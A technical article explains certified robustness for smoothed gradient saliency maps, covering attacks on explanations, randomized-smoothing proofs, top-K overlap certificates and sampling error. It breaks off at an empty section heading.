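# Certified robustness for smoothed gradient explanations

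## Saliency maps, attacks on them, and what a certificate promises

A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter most to a neural network's prediction. For a network that classifies photographs, the map gives each pixel a score, usually displayed as a heatmap over the photograph. Changes to the photograph that are too small to notice can greatly change the map while the predicted class stays the same. Researchers working on certified robustness for explanations look for methods that prove a limit on how much the map can change. Most of these methods rely on smoothing, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input and makes the proof possible.

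### Gradient saliency maps and SmoothGrad

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed ranking pixels by the gradient of that score, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes slightly. They began with a linear score, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Near any one input, a linear function also approximates a deep network's score, and its weights are the partial derivatives of S at that input. The absolute values of these derivatives form the saliency map. For a colour image, each pixel has one derivative per colour channel, and they kept the largest of the three absolute values.

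A score with three inputs is enough to show the map and its weakness. Let S(x) be the larger of

u = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ and v = x₁ + 4x₂ − 2x₃.

Networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) compute functions of this kind, with linear pieces that meet at creases. At x = (1, 0.66, 0.5), u is 2.66 and v is 2.64, so u sets the score. The gradient is (3, 1, −2), the map is (3, 1, 2), and feature 1 ranks first. Raising x₂ by 0.02 makes u 2.68 and v 2.72, so v now sets the score. The score rises by about 2%, but the map becomes (1, 4, 2), and feature 2 moves from last place to first.

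Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that jumps like this one cause the speckle that gradient maps of photographs usually show. They followed the derivatives for a single pixel along a path so short that the images at its two ends look identical. The derivatives swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy was to average the gradient over a neighbourhood of the input:

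SmoothGrad(x) = (1/q) · [∇S(x + ε₁) + … + ∇S(x + ε_q)],

where each ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and more than about 50 copies brought little visible change.

The gradients in this average keep their signs, so derivatives of +2 in one noisy copy and −2 in another cancel to zero, whereas their absolute values would average to 2. Smilkov and colleagues treated taking the absolute value as a display choice. It gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certificate of the kind discussed below, but its method takes absolute values and rescales them before averaging. Its proofs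 therefore cover a close variant of SmoothGrad rather than SmoothGrad itself.

In the three-input example with σ = 0.2, about 51% of the noisy copies of x fall on the side where u is larger. The exact average of the gradients is (2.02, 2.47, −2), and it becomes (1.96, 2.57, −2) after the same change of 0.02 in x₂. No entry moves by more than about 0.1, whereas one jumped by 3 without smoothing. But features 1 and 3 swap places in the ranking by magnitude, because they were almost tied. Smoothing limits how much the values change, but a guarantee about ranks also requires a gap between the values.

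### The attack of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for such jumps in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Their attacker tries to change the saliency map as much as possible while changing each pixel value by at most ε and keeping the predicted class the same.

In the version that targets the top features, the attacker scales the map so that its scores sum to one and notes the k highest-scoring features of the original image. The attacker then shifts every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the combined score of those k features, limiting each pixel's total change to ε. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 such steps of size 0.5. The attacker keeps the image with the lowest combined score among those that still receive the original label.

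Choosing a direction requires the gradient of the map, which involves second derivatives of the class score. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, so in the example above, the nearby crease can't be detected from the derivatives at x. To avoid this problem, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, and computed the steps on this substitute network. The resulting images worked against the original network.

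They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and attacked three kinds of map: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input) and DeepLIFT (which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference image). As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. For all three kinds of map, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels on average remained in the top 1,000, whereas two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%. The overall shape of the maps changed little under these random changes.

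The deliberate attacks distorted the saliency maps far more than random changes did, without altering the labels or much affecting the network's confidence. Integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb. In another version of the attack, the attacker chooses the region the map should highlight. For a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, this made all three maps highlight a cloud above the truck. These results come from a small network of the 2010s, so they show that the attack works but do not measure how fragile a current model is.

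Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Ghorbani and colleagues worked this out for a score of the form g(w·x), a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. For this score, each entry of the gradient changes, relative to its size, by (w·δ)·g″/g′. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the n weights are equal in size and their squares sum to one, the absolute weights sum to √n, which is about 388 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image.

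The relative change in that model is the same for every feature, so the whole map grows or shrinks together and no feature changes rank. Reordering requires a network that applies different weights in different places, as with u and v. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the model is also too simple because the perturbation that disturbs its map most also disturbs its prediction most. They showed with a two-layer network that these two directions can differ, which allows an attacker to change the map while keeping the label.

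They add that the map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The sensitivity itself changes abruptly between the two, and a user has no way of seeing that. A doctor who uses the bright region of a map to choose a biopsy site could receive a correct diagnosis from the network and still put the needle in the wrong place.

One use of such maps is in screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Quellec, Charrière and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, used gradient maps to mark lesions in photographs of the retina, because many clinicians would not trust a black box with their patients' health and their own liability. They found that even in unaltered photographs, the gradient can highlight dust on the lens that resembles a lesion, and it exaggerates harmless spots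 near real lesions.

A hospital in Navarre, Spain, has used a related tool in routine screening for diabetic retinopathy since July 2020. When the software recommends a referral, it shows general practitioners the retinal photograph with circles that condense an integrated-gradients map (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025, *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*).

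Such marks may affect what doctors conclude, though the evidence is modest. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) had nine ophthalmologists grade 1,804 retinal images each. On cases with disease, the doctors chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% when they saw the network's grades, and 61.5% when they also saw the map. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the gain from the map itself is uncertain. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* reports that maps of healthy retinas can also lead graders to see disease that is not there, although the effect faded as graders gained practice. These findings concern maps of unaltered photographs, so it is reasonable to infer that a manipulated map would mislead a grader, but they do not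 show it directly.

### Top-K overlap and its worst case

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much of a map survives a perturbation by counting the features that are among the K highest both before and after. Most later work on certificates starts from this top-K overlap. Suppose a perturbation changes the scores of six features from (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The top three features change from 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 4 and 1. Features 1 and 3 are in both sets, so the overlap is 2, or 0.67 after dividing by K. The measure ignores order within the top K, so feature 1 counts in full even though it fell from first to third.

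The measure compares two maps of the same network because nobody knows the correct saliency map of a deep network, which is also why Smilkov and colleagues judged their own maps by eye. Levine and colleagues defend the use of ranks by arguing that absolute scores mean little. People rescale a map before they display it, and often clip the highest values so that more than a few pixels are visible. Doubling every score would change neither the displayed map nor the overlap.

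Ghorbani and colleagues limited the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ, which is the largest change to any single value. Levine and colleagues limit its ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and adapted the attack to match. The two norms can differ greatly in high dimensions. If all 150,528 values change by 8 on the scale of 255, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 in units where pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the ℓ2 norm is about 12. An ℓ2 guarantee would therefore need a radius of about 12 to cover every perturbation allowed in the original attack at ε = 8.

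Write R(x, x̃, K) for the overlap between the maps of an input x and a perturbed input x̃. Levine and colleagues define the worst case within radius ρ as

R*(x, K) = the minimum of R(x, x̃, K) over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

A user would like to know R*, but it probably can't be computed for a deep network. R* is a minimum over a ball in a space of perhaps 150,000 dimensions, and the problem is not convex, so a search that moves downhill can stop at a perturbation that is only the worst in its own neighbourhood. An attack is a search of this kind. If it finds a perturbation that leaves an overlap of 240 out of 1,000, then R* is at most 240, and a better attack might lower that bound to 50.

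A certificate is a lower bound on R*, a number R^cert that can be computed efficiently and comes with a proof that R^cert ≤ R*. If the certificate is 100 in the case just described, every perturbation within the radius leaves at least 100 of the top 1,000 features in place, including perturbations that no attacker has thought of yet. The true worst case then lies between 100 and 240. The definition does not require the label to stay the same, so the certificate also covers perturbations that change the prediction. When the smoothed map is computed from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 95%.

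The proof does not guarantee that the certified number is useful. Every map has an overlap of at least zero, so a certificate close to zero is vacuous. A stable map can also be wrong. For example, a method that highlighted the centre of every image, regardless of its content, would receive a perfect certificate.

### Certificates and empirical defences

Researchers have also proposed empirical defences, which aim to make explanations more robust but come without proof. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) lists extra training penalties, more robust sampling for methods that probe the network with altered inputs, and detectors meant to recognise perturbed images. The evidence for such a defence is that it withstood the attacks its designers ran, and those attacks may have been too weak. Without the softplus trick, an attacker using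 a ReLU network's own second derivatives would have found no direction to move in and might have wrongly concluded that its maps were safe.

Training a network to resist attacks on its labels does not also protect its saliency maps. Levine and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits to resist attacks on its classifications, then attacked its saliency maps with K set to a quarter of the features. The average overlap was 58.5%, against 57.3% for a network with ordinary training. When they trained a network specifically to resist attacks on its maps, the overlap under the same attack rose above 80%. This large improvement may well be real, but it was measured against only one attack. A certificate will usually give a lower figure than such a test, because the proof must cover every perturbation in the ball.

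Certificates guarantee different kinds of similarity. Levine and colleagues guarantee a top-K overlap, a single number for the whole image. Other certificates surveyed by Anani and colleagues limit the numerical distance between the two maps or protect the ranking of the top features. In their own work, Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately as staying inside or outside the top share of the map, and abstain where they can prove neither.

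The other choice is whether the proof gets its bound from the noise or from the network itself. When ρ is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of x and of x̃ are drawn from nearly the same distribution, so their averaged maps cannot differ by much, whatever the network does. A proof based on the noise needs only a map whose values lie within known limits. Levine and colleagues could therefore treat the classifier as a black box and compute certificates for images of ImageNet size, but those certificates cover only the averaged map. They also describe an earlier method that gets its bound from the network. For ReLU networks, it calculates how far the input can move before it leaves its linear piece, and inside that radius the plain gradient map does not change. In the three-input example, the crease is 0.0055 from x, about a quarter of the length of the perturbation that ranked feature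 2 first.

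## How averaging over Gaussian noise limits change

Averaging a bounded function over Gaussian noise limits how quickly the result can change as the input changes. Researchers first used this fact in randomized smoothing, a method for protecting a classifier's labels. A smoothed classifier runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input before the returned class can change. Levine and colleagues extended the argument from class votes to pixel scores.

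### The limit and its scale

Let h be any function that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, such as one entry of a suitably scaled saliency map. Let h̄(x) be the exact average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ, ignoring the error from averaging over only finitely many noisy copies of x.

The limit on h̄ is simplest on a stretched scale. Φ(a) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is at most a. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which a share p of the draws fall. Half of the draws fall below 0 and 80% fall below 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84. The central lemma is that, for every input x and every perturbation δ,

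|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ.

Φ⁻¹(h̄) is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1/σ, so moving the input by a distance of σ changes it by at most 1.

The limit on the change in h̄ itself is strictest when h̄ is near 0 or 1. If σ = 0.2 and the perturbation has length 0.03, Φ⁻¹(h̄) can change by at most 0.15. An average of 0.5 can then fall to 0.440, but an average of 0.99 can fall only to 0.985. An average within 0.01 of the maximum means that low-scoring noisy copies are rare, and a small change to the input cannot make them common.

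### Why a half-space is the worst case

To prove the lemma, we fix x and δ and write p for h̄(x). We then look for the function whose average falls the most between x and x + δ, among all functions whose average at x is p. The average of this worst function at x + δ is a lower bound on the average of every other such function there.

Cohen and colleagues had proved the key step for functions that output only 0 or 1. Levine and colleagues reduced the general case to this case with a coin flip. For each noisy copy z, a coin is tossed that lands heads with probability h(z). The overall probability of heads is then h̄(x) when the noise is centred on x, and h̄(x + δ) when it is centred on x + δ. The remaining step is to find how low the second probability can be if the first is p.

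Some noisy copies become more likely after the move and others less likely. The ratio of the new probability density to the old one at a point z is

exp[(2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²].

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x along the direction of δ, and it increases as z moves in that direction. With σ = 0.2 and ‖δ‖ = 0.03, points 0.2 ahead of x become about 15% more likely and points 0.2 behind it about 15% less likely.

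An adversary designing the coin would therefore assign heads first where the ratio is lowest, which is as far behind x as possible, then extend the heads region forward until it had probability p under the original noise. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the boundary perpendicular to δ.

No other design gives the adversary a lower probability of heads after the move. Let λ be the ratio at the boundary. Any other coin with the same probability of heads at x must have less of that probability inside the half-space and equally more outside it. After the move, each unit removed from inside becomes at most λ units, while each unit added outside becomes at least λ. The exchange therefore cannot lower the final probability of heads. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two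 distributions produced a sample.

It remains to compute the probability of the half-space after the move. The region is

S = {z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p)}.

Measured along δ in units of σ, the noise is a single standard normal draw, however many pixels the image has. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) units ahead of x, so S has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p at x. Moving the centre by δ brings it ‖δ‖/σ units closer to the boundary, and the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The half-space that faces the other way gives the largest possible rise by the same calculation. Together,

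Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ h̄(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to all three parts gives the lemma.

The three-input score in the previous section contains a half-space of this kind because the crease between u and v is flat. With σ = 0.2, u is larger than v in 51.1% of the noisy copies of x. Raising x₂ by 0.02 lowers that share to 47.8%. By the lemma, a move of this length cannot lower the share below 47.1%, and a move straight across the crease would reach that bound exactly.

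Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, independently found a proof based on slopes. With σ = 1, the slope of h̄ in any direction is the average of the product of h(x + ε) and the component of ε in that direction. Among all functions with average p, a half-space again gives the largest slope, which is the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one divided by that height, so multiplying the two slopes shows that Φ⁻¹(h̄) has a slope of at most 1.

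They also showed that the slope of h̄ itself is at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, a cruder limit that leaves out Φ. This limit can't guarantee the order of two averages beyond a radius of 0.63σ, even if one average is close to 1 and the other close to 0. The radius from the lemma grows without bound as the averages approach those values.

### Keeping two features in order

A saliency map has one average for each feature. Suppose that feature i has a higher average than feature j at x, and that an attacker may move x by up to ρ. By the lemma, Φ⁻¹(h̄_i) falls by at most ρ/σ and Φ⁻¹(h̄_j) rises by at most ρ/σ. Feature i therefore stays at or above feature j if

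Φ⁻¹(h̄_i(x)) − ρ/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(h̄_j(x)) + ρ/σ.

Moving both shifts to the left and applying Φ gives the theorem of Levine and colleagues. If

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄_i(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄_j(x),

then h̄_i(x̃) ≥ h̄_j(x̃) for every x̃ within distance ρ of x.

The factor of 2 is needed because one perturbation can lower feature i and raise feature j at the same time. The rule applies both shifts to h̄_i and compares the result with the original h̄_j, so the left side is lower than feature i can actually go.

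Take h̄_i = 0.8, h̄_j = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03. Then 2ρ/σ is 0.30, and Φ⁻¹(0.8) − 0.30 is 0.542. The lowered value is Φ(0.542), or about 0.706. This exceeds 0.5, so the order is certified. Solving for the largest radius that still passes gives

ρ = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(h̄_i) − Φ⁻¹(h̄_j)] = 0.1 × 0.842 ≈ 0.084.

The actual limits on the two averages show the same result:

| Radius ρ | Lowest possible h̄_i | Highest possible h̄_j | Order certified |
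|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | yes |
| 0.03 | 0.755 | 0.560 | yes |
| 0.06 | 0.706 | 0.618 | yes |
| 0.084 | 0.663 | 0.663 | yes, just |
| 0.10 | 0.634 | 0.691 | no |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.084 could change a single value by about 21 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The same perturbation spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph would change each by about 0.06 of a level.

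Cohen and colleagues use the same formula for a classifier, with the probabilities of the two most frequent classes in place of h̄_i and h̄_j. The classifier assigns each noisy copy to one class, so the class probabilities add up to 1. With only two classes, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.8), or 0.168. Saliency scores can average 0.8 and 0.5 because two pixels can both score highly in the same noisy copy. The theorem holds for any two scores, however they are related.

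### What the proof requires and what it leaves out

The scores must have known limits. Raw gradients have no such limits, so a few noisy copies with enormous gradients could dominate the average, and a small change to the input could make those copies noticeably more or less likely. This is why Levine and colleagues scale the map of each noisy copy before averaging. Scores between 0 and any known maximum would also work after division by that maximum.

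The noise must also have a known distribution, with the same σ at x and at x̃. Gaussian noise is convenient because it is the same in every direction, so only the ℓ2 length of the perturbation matters. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) handles other kinds of noise by bounding how much the probability of a region can grow when the noise shifts. The Neyman–Pearson lemma still identifies the worst region, but its shape is usually harder to work with than a half-space. The paper also proves that smoothing is severely limited in high dimensions for norms such as ℓ∞.

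The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, so h need not be continuous or come from a gradient. The result therefore holds for ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump at the boundaries between linear regions.

Because the theorem is this general, its proof must allow for functions far worse than the one in use. In the three-input example, scaling each map so that its largest entry is 1 gives (1, 0.33, 0.67) where u is larger and (0.25, 1, 0.5) where v is larger. With σ = 0.2, the averages at x are 0.633, 0.659 and 0.585. The theorem certifies that feature 2 stays above feature 3 within a radius of about 0.020. For this function, though, their order changes only when u is larger in more than 60% of the noisy copies, which requires a move of 0.045. The certified radius is less than half the true distance because it must also hold for functions in which both features move at the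 maximum rate.

A better proof cannot enlarge the certificate without more information about h. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is tight. For any perturbation beyond it, some classifier with the same probabilities at x changes its prediction. The same holds for the order of two saliency scores. Let h_i be 1 on a half-space that extends behind x and contains the noisy input with probability 0.8, and let h_j be 1 on everything ahead of x. Their averages at x are 0.8 and 0.5, and their order reverses when x moves forward by just over 0.084.

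*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) can increase a classifier's certified radius by also using the slope of the smoothed function at x. The radius does not improve if this slope equals that of the worst-case half-space. If the slope is zero and the winning class has probability 0.6, the radius rises from 0.25σ to slightly below 0.84σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses an estimate of how fast the network itself can change near x. The certificate then depends on the network again, and it could be invalid if the estimate is too low.

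The certified radius is proportional to σ if the averages stay the same, but they rarely do, because more noise hides more of the image. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were certified as correct within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, 44% were labelled correctly and 12% were certified within a radius of 3.0. Salman and colleagues raised the 49% to 56% without changing the formula, by training the underlying network on noisy versions of images altered to fool the smoothed classifier.

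Training matters because the theorem provides a large radius only when the averages are far apart. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) starts from the formula of Cohen and colleagues and notes that, although it holds for any network, useful certificates usually require one trained to cope with noise. Similarly, if noise scrambles the ranking of features in each copy's saliency map, the averages of different features end up close together and the certified radii are tiny.

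### From differential privacy to a tight bound

The first certificate of this type came from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires random noise in the computation so that changing one record has little effect on the distribution of results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

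Their guarantee has two parameters, here called β and γ. For any set of outputs, the probability at x is at most e^β times the probability at x + δ, plus γ. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that the average of a score between 0 and 1 obeys the same inequality:

h̄(x) ≤ e^β · h̄(x + δ) + γ.

The proof is short. The average of such a score equals the integral, over all levels s from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds s. The privacy inequality holds at each level, so it holds for the integral. Using it once for feature i and once for feature j shows that i stays ahead if

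h̄_i(x) > e^(2β) · h̄_j(x) + (1 + e^β)γ.

The 2 in the exponent has the same origin as the 2 in 2ρ/σ.

The classical formula for Gaussian noise gives γ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²β²/2ρ²) for β up to 1, and the user picks the β that gives the largest radius. For averages of 0.8 and 0.5 with σ = 0.2, the best choice is β ≈ 0.21, which gives a radius of about 0.014. At that radius, the two terms on the right are 0.761 and 0.039. The radius is about a sixth of the 0.084 from the theorem and is too small to certify the order at ρ = 0.03.

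Most of the loss in this example comes from the classical formula for γ. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) showed that this formula is far from tight when β is small, and replaced it with an exact calculation based on Φ. With the exact γ, the best choice in the example is β = 0, and the radius rises to about 0.076. Under the inequality, every average can then move by the same 0.15, so the two averages meet at 0.65. The rest of the difference comes from the lemma, under which an average of 0.8 can fall only to 0.678 at that radius.

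*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) gave a better radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues later obtained the tight radius for classifiers by working directly with the worst-case half-space. Levine and colleagues and Salman and colleagues each extended this result to any function with values between 0 and 1, which makes it usable for saliency maps.

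The first certificate was weak because it described the noise with a single pair of parameters, a limitation that privacy researchers have since removed. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the effect of Gaussian noise with a curve, Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). Setting α = 1 − p and μ = ‖δ‖/σ gives the lower limit in the lemma. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) derives the same curve from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses it to certify defences that add noise in several steps, each of which can depend on the results of earlier ones. The certified radius is the same as for a single step with equivalent noise.

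## From ordered pairs to a certified top-K overlap

The theorem on ordered pairs determines whether one feature can fall below another within a radius ρ. The map of an ImageNet photograph contains about 11 billion such pairs, but a top-K certificate needs only one comparison for each overlap it tests.

### The counting argument

Write h̄_[i] for the i-th largest value in the population map, which is the exact average over all noise. Write

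L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ)

for the lowered value in the pairwise theorem. In their Theorem 2, Levine and colleagues compare the feature at rank i with the feature at rank 2K − i. If

L(h̄_[i](x)) ≥ h̄_[2K−i](x),

then at least i of the top K features at x are also in the top K at every x̃ within distance ρ. The certificate R^cert is the largest i, up to K, that satisfies the condition.

Their proof needs slightly less than this. It works with rank 2K − i + 1, whose value is the same or lower and therefore easier to beat:

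L(h̄_[i](x)) ≥ h̄_[2K−i+1](x).

If this holds, every feature ranked 1 to i passes the pairwise test against every feature ranked 2K − i + 1 or lower, because L increases with z. No feature in the second group can then outrank one in the first anywhere within the radius.

Now suppose a perturbation leaves fewer than i of the old top K in place. Then at least K − i + 1 newcomers must have entered the top K. Only K − i features, at ranks K + 1 to 2K − i, lie between the old top K and the outsiders, so at least one newcomer is an outsider. All i leaders still score at least as high as this outsider, so they are in the new top K as well as the old one. At least i features therefore stayed in place, which contradicts the assumption.

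For example, with K = 10 and i = 7, an overlap below 7 requires at least four newcomers to the top 10. At most three of them can come from ranks 11, 12 and 13, so at least one comes from rank 14 or lower. The original top seven all stay at or above that newcomer.

An exact tie at the edge of the new top K could invalidate this argument. Levine and colleagues assume such ties are very unlikely, and requiring a strict inequality in the condition removes the problem. Ties in the original map don't affect the proof, which holds however they are broken.

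The printed condition is valid, but it can never certify full overlap. At i = K it compares rank K with itself, and L(z) is below z for every z between 0 and 1, so the condition fails. The sharper condition compares rank K with rank K + 1.

The correction raises a certificate by at most one feature. If the sharper condition holds at i, the printed condition holds at i − 1, because both use the same lower rank and the value at rank i − 1 is at least as high as that at rank i. One feature is a third of the map's top set when K = 3 but negligible when K = 30,000.

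The sharper condition is the best possible given only the averages. Suppose it fails at i. As in the worst case for two features, let the features at ranks i to K be half-spaces behind x, and let the features at ranks K + 1 to 2K − i + 1 be half-spaces ahead of x. A move of length ρ then lifts every feature in the second group above every feature in the first, so at most i − 1 of the old top K remain in the top K.

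### A worked example

Take a population map with eight features, already sorted:

0.95, 0.80, 0.55, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01.

Let K = 3, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, so that 2ρ/σ = 0.30. The lowered values of the top three features are 0.911, 0.706 and 0.431.

The printed condition fails at i = 3 because 0.431 is less than 0.55. It holds at i = 2 because 0.706 is greater than 0.35, the value at rank 4, so it certifies 2 of 3. The sharper condition holds at i = 3 because 0.431 is greater than 0.35, so it certifies 3 of 3.

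The largest radius for each overlap follows from the formula (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(higher value) − Φ⁻¹(lower value)]:

| Certified overlap | Printed condition: ranks compared | Largest radius | Sharper condition: ranks compared | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 and 5 | 0.249 | 1 and 6 | 0.293 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 and 4 | 0.123 | 2 and 5 | 0.168 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 and 3 | none | 3 and 4 | 0.051 |

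Requiring a smaller overlap moves the two ranks further apart, which widens the gap between their values. This matters most for large maps. With K = 30,000, full overlap depends on the gap between the values at ranks 30,000 and 30,001, which is probably tiny, while an overlap of one half depends on the gap between the values at ranks 15,000 and 45,001.

### Sampling error

No one can compute the population map of a deep network exactly, so users work with the sampled map h̃, the average over q noisy copies. A certificate has to allow for the difference between the two maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) draws the same distinction between expected and empirical SmoothGrad.

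Levine and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to the average of q independent draws that lie between 0 and 1, and bounds the probability that this average differs from its expected value by c or more:

Pr(|h̃_i − h̄_i| ≥ c) ≤ 2e^(−2qc²).

This covers one feature, but the counting argument needs all n estimates to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of them is off by c or more is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, 2n·e^(−2qc²). This union bound holds even though all n averages come from the same noisy copies. Setting it equal to 1 − p and solving for c gives

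c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) ).

With probability at least p, every entry of the sampled map is then within c of the population map. The condition becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̃_[i] − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c ≥ h̃_[2K−i+1].

The c inside the brackets allows for an estimate at rank i that is too high, and the other c for an estimate at the lower rank that is too low.

For an ImageNet photograph, n = 150,528. With p = 0.95 and SmoothGrad's usual 50 noisy copies, c is 0.395. Certifying the order of two features would then require their averages to be 0.79 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, even at a radius of zero. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031 and the required gap to 0.062.

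The number of features affects c much less than the number of copies does. With 8,192 copies, c would be 0.015 for a single feature, and it only doubles to 0.031 for all 150,528. Raising p from 95% to 99.9% then increases c from 0.031 to 0.035. Halving c takes four times as many copies.

Suppose the eight values of the example were the highest in a sampled map of 150,528 values. With 8,192 copies, the left side of the sharper condition at i = 3 is 0.370, which still exceeds 0.35, so the certificate remains 3 of 3, but the largest radius for full overlap shrinks from 0.051 to 0.035. With 50 copies, the left side at i = 1 is 0.041, which is below the value of 0.10 at rank 6, so the condition fails even at i = 1 and no overlap is certified.

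*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) approximates how the certified radius for a label depends on the number of samples. That calculation involves a single class probability, whereas a saliency certificate depends on two averages that may be so close together that the sampling error is as large as the gap between them.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives unnecessarily wide intervals for averages near 0 or 1, because it uses the same c for every average. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, reviews intervals for class votes that narrow as the vote share approaches 0 or 1. They apply directly if each noisy copy's map contains only 0s and 1s, because every entry is then a vote. One such interval is Clopper–Pearson, which uses the exact binomial probabilities. For a feature that scores 1 in 1%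 of 8,192 copies, it extends only about 0.007 above the observed share, compared with 0.031 under Hoeffding with the same union bound over all features. For an average of 0.5, the widths differ by only about 10%.

### The full procedure and its cost

With the sharper condition, the procedure for an input x has six steps.

1. Fix the noise level σ, the number of copies q and the confidence p. Calculate c from q, p and the number of features n.
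2. Draw q independent samples of Gaussian noise and add each to x.
3. For each noisy copy, compute the gradient of the class score, take absolute values, and scale the map so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. This step takes q gradient computations.
4. Average the q maps and sort the n averages from highest to lowest.
5. Choose K and ρ. Starting at i = K and counting down, test whether Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̃_[i] − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c is at least h̃_[2K−i+1]. Treat the test as failed if h̃_[i] is no larger than c.
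6. Report the first i that passes, or zero if none does.

Step 3 accounts for almost all of the computation. With q = 8,192, it requires 8,192 gradient computations, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. That is about 164 times as many as an ordinary SmoothGrad map from 50 copies.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that label certificates with up to 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues about 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card of that time. At that speed, 8,192 forward passes take about 9 seconds. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long, so a saliency certificate would take perhaps half a minute. The time would be shorter on newer hardware and longer for larger networks.

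The same gradients can be used for every K and every ρ. Every certificate calculated from the n estimates is valid if all the estimates lie within c of their true values, which is the only random event in the guarantee. A user can therefore plot the certified overlap against the radius without more computation or a higher chance of error. Changing σ requires new noisy copies.

### Cheaper certificates

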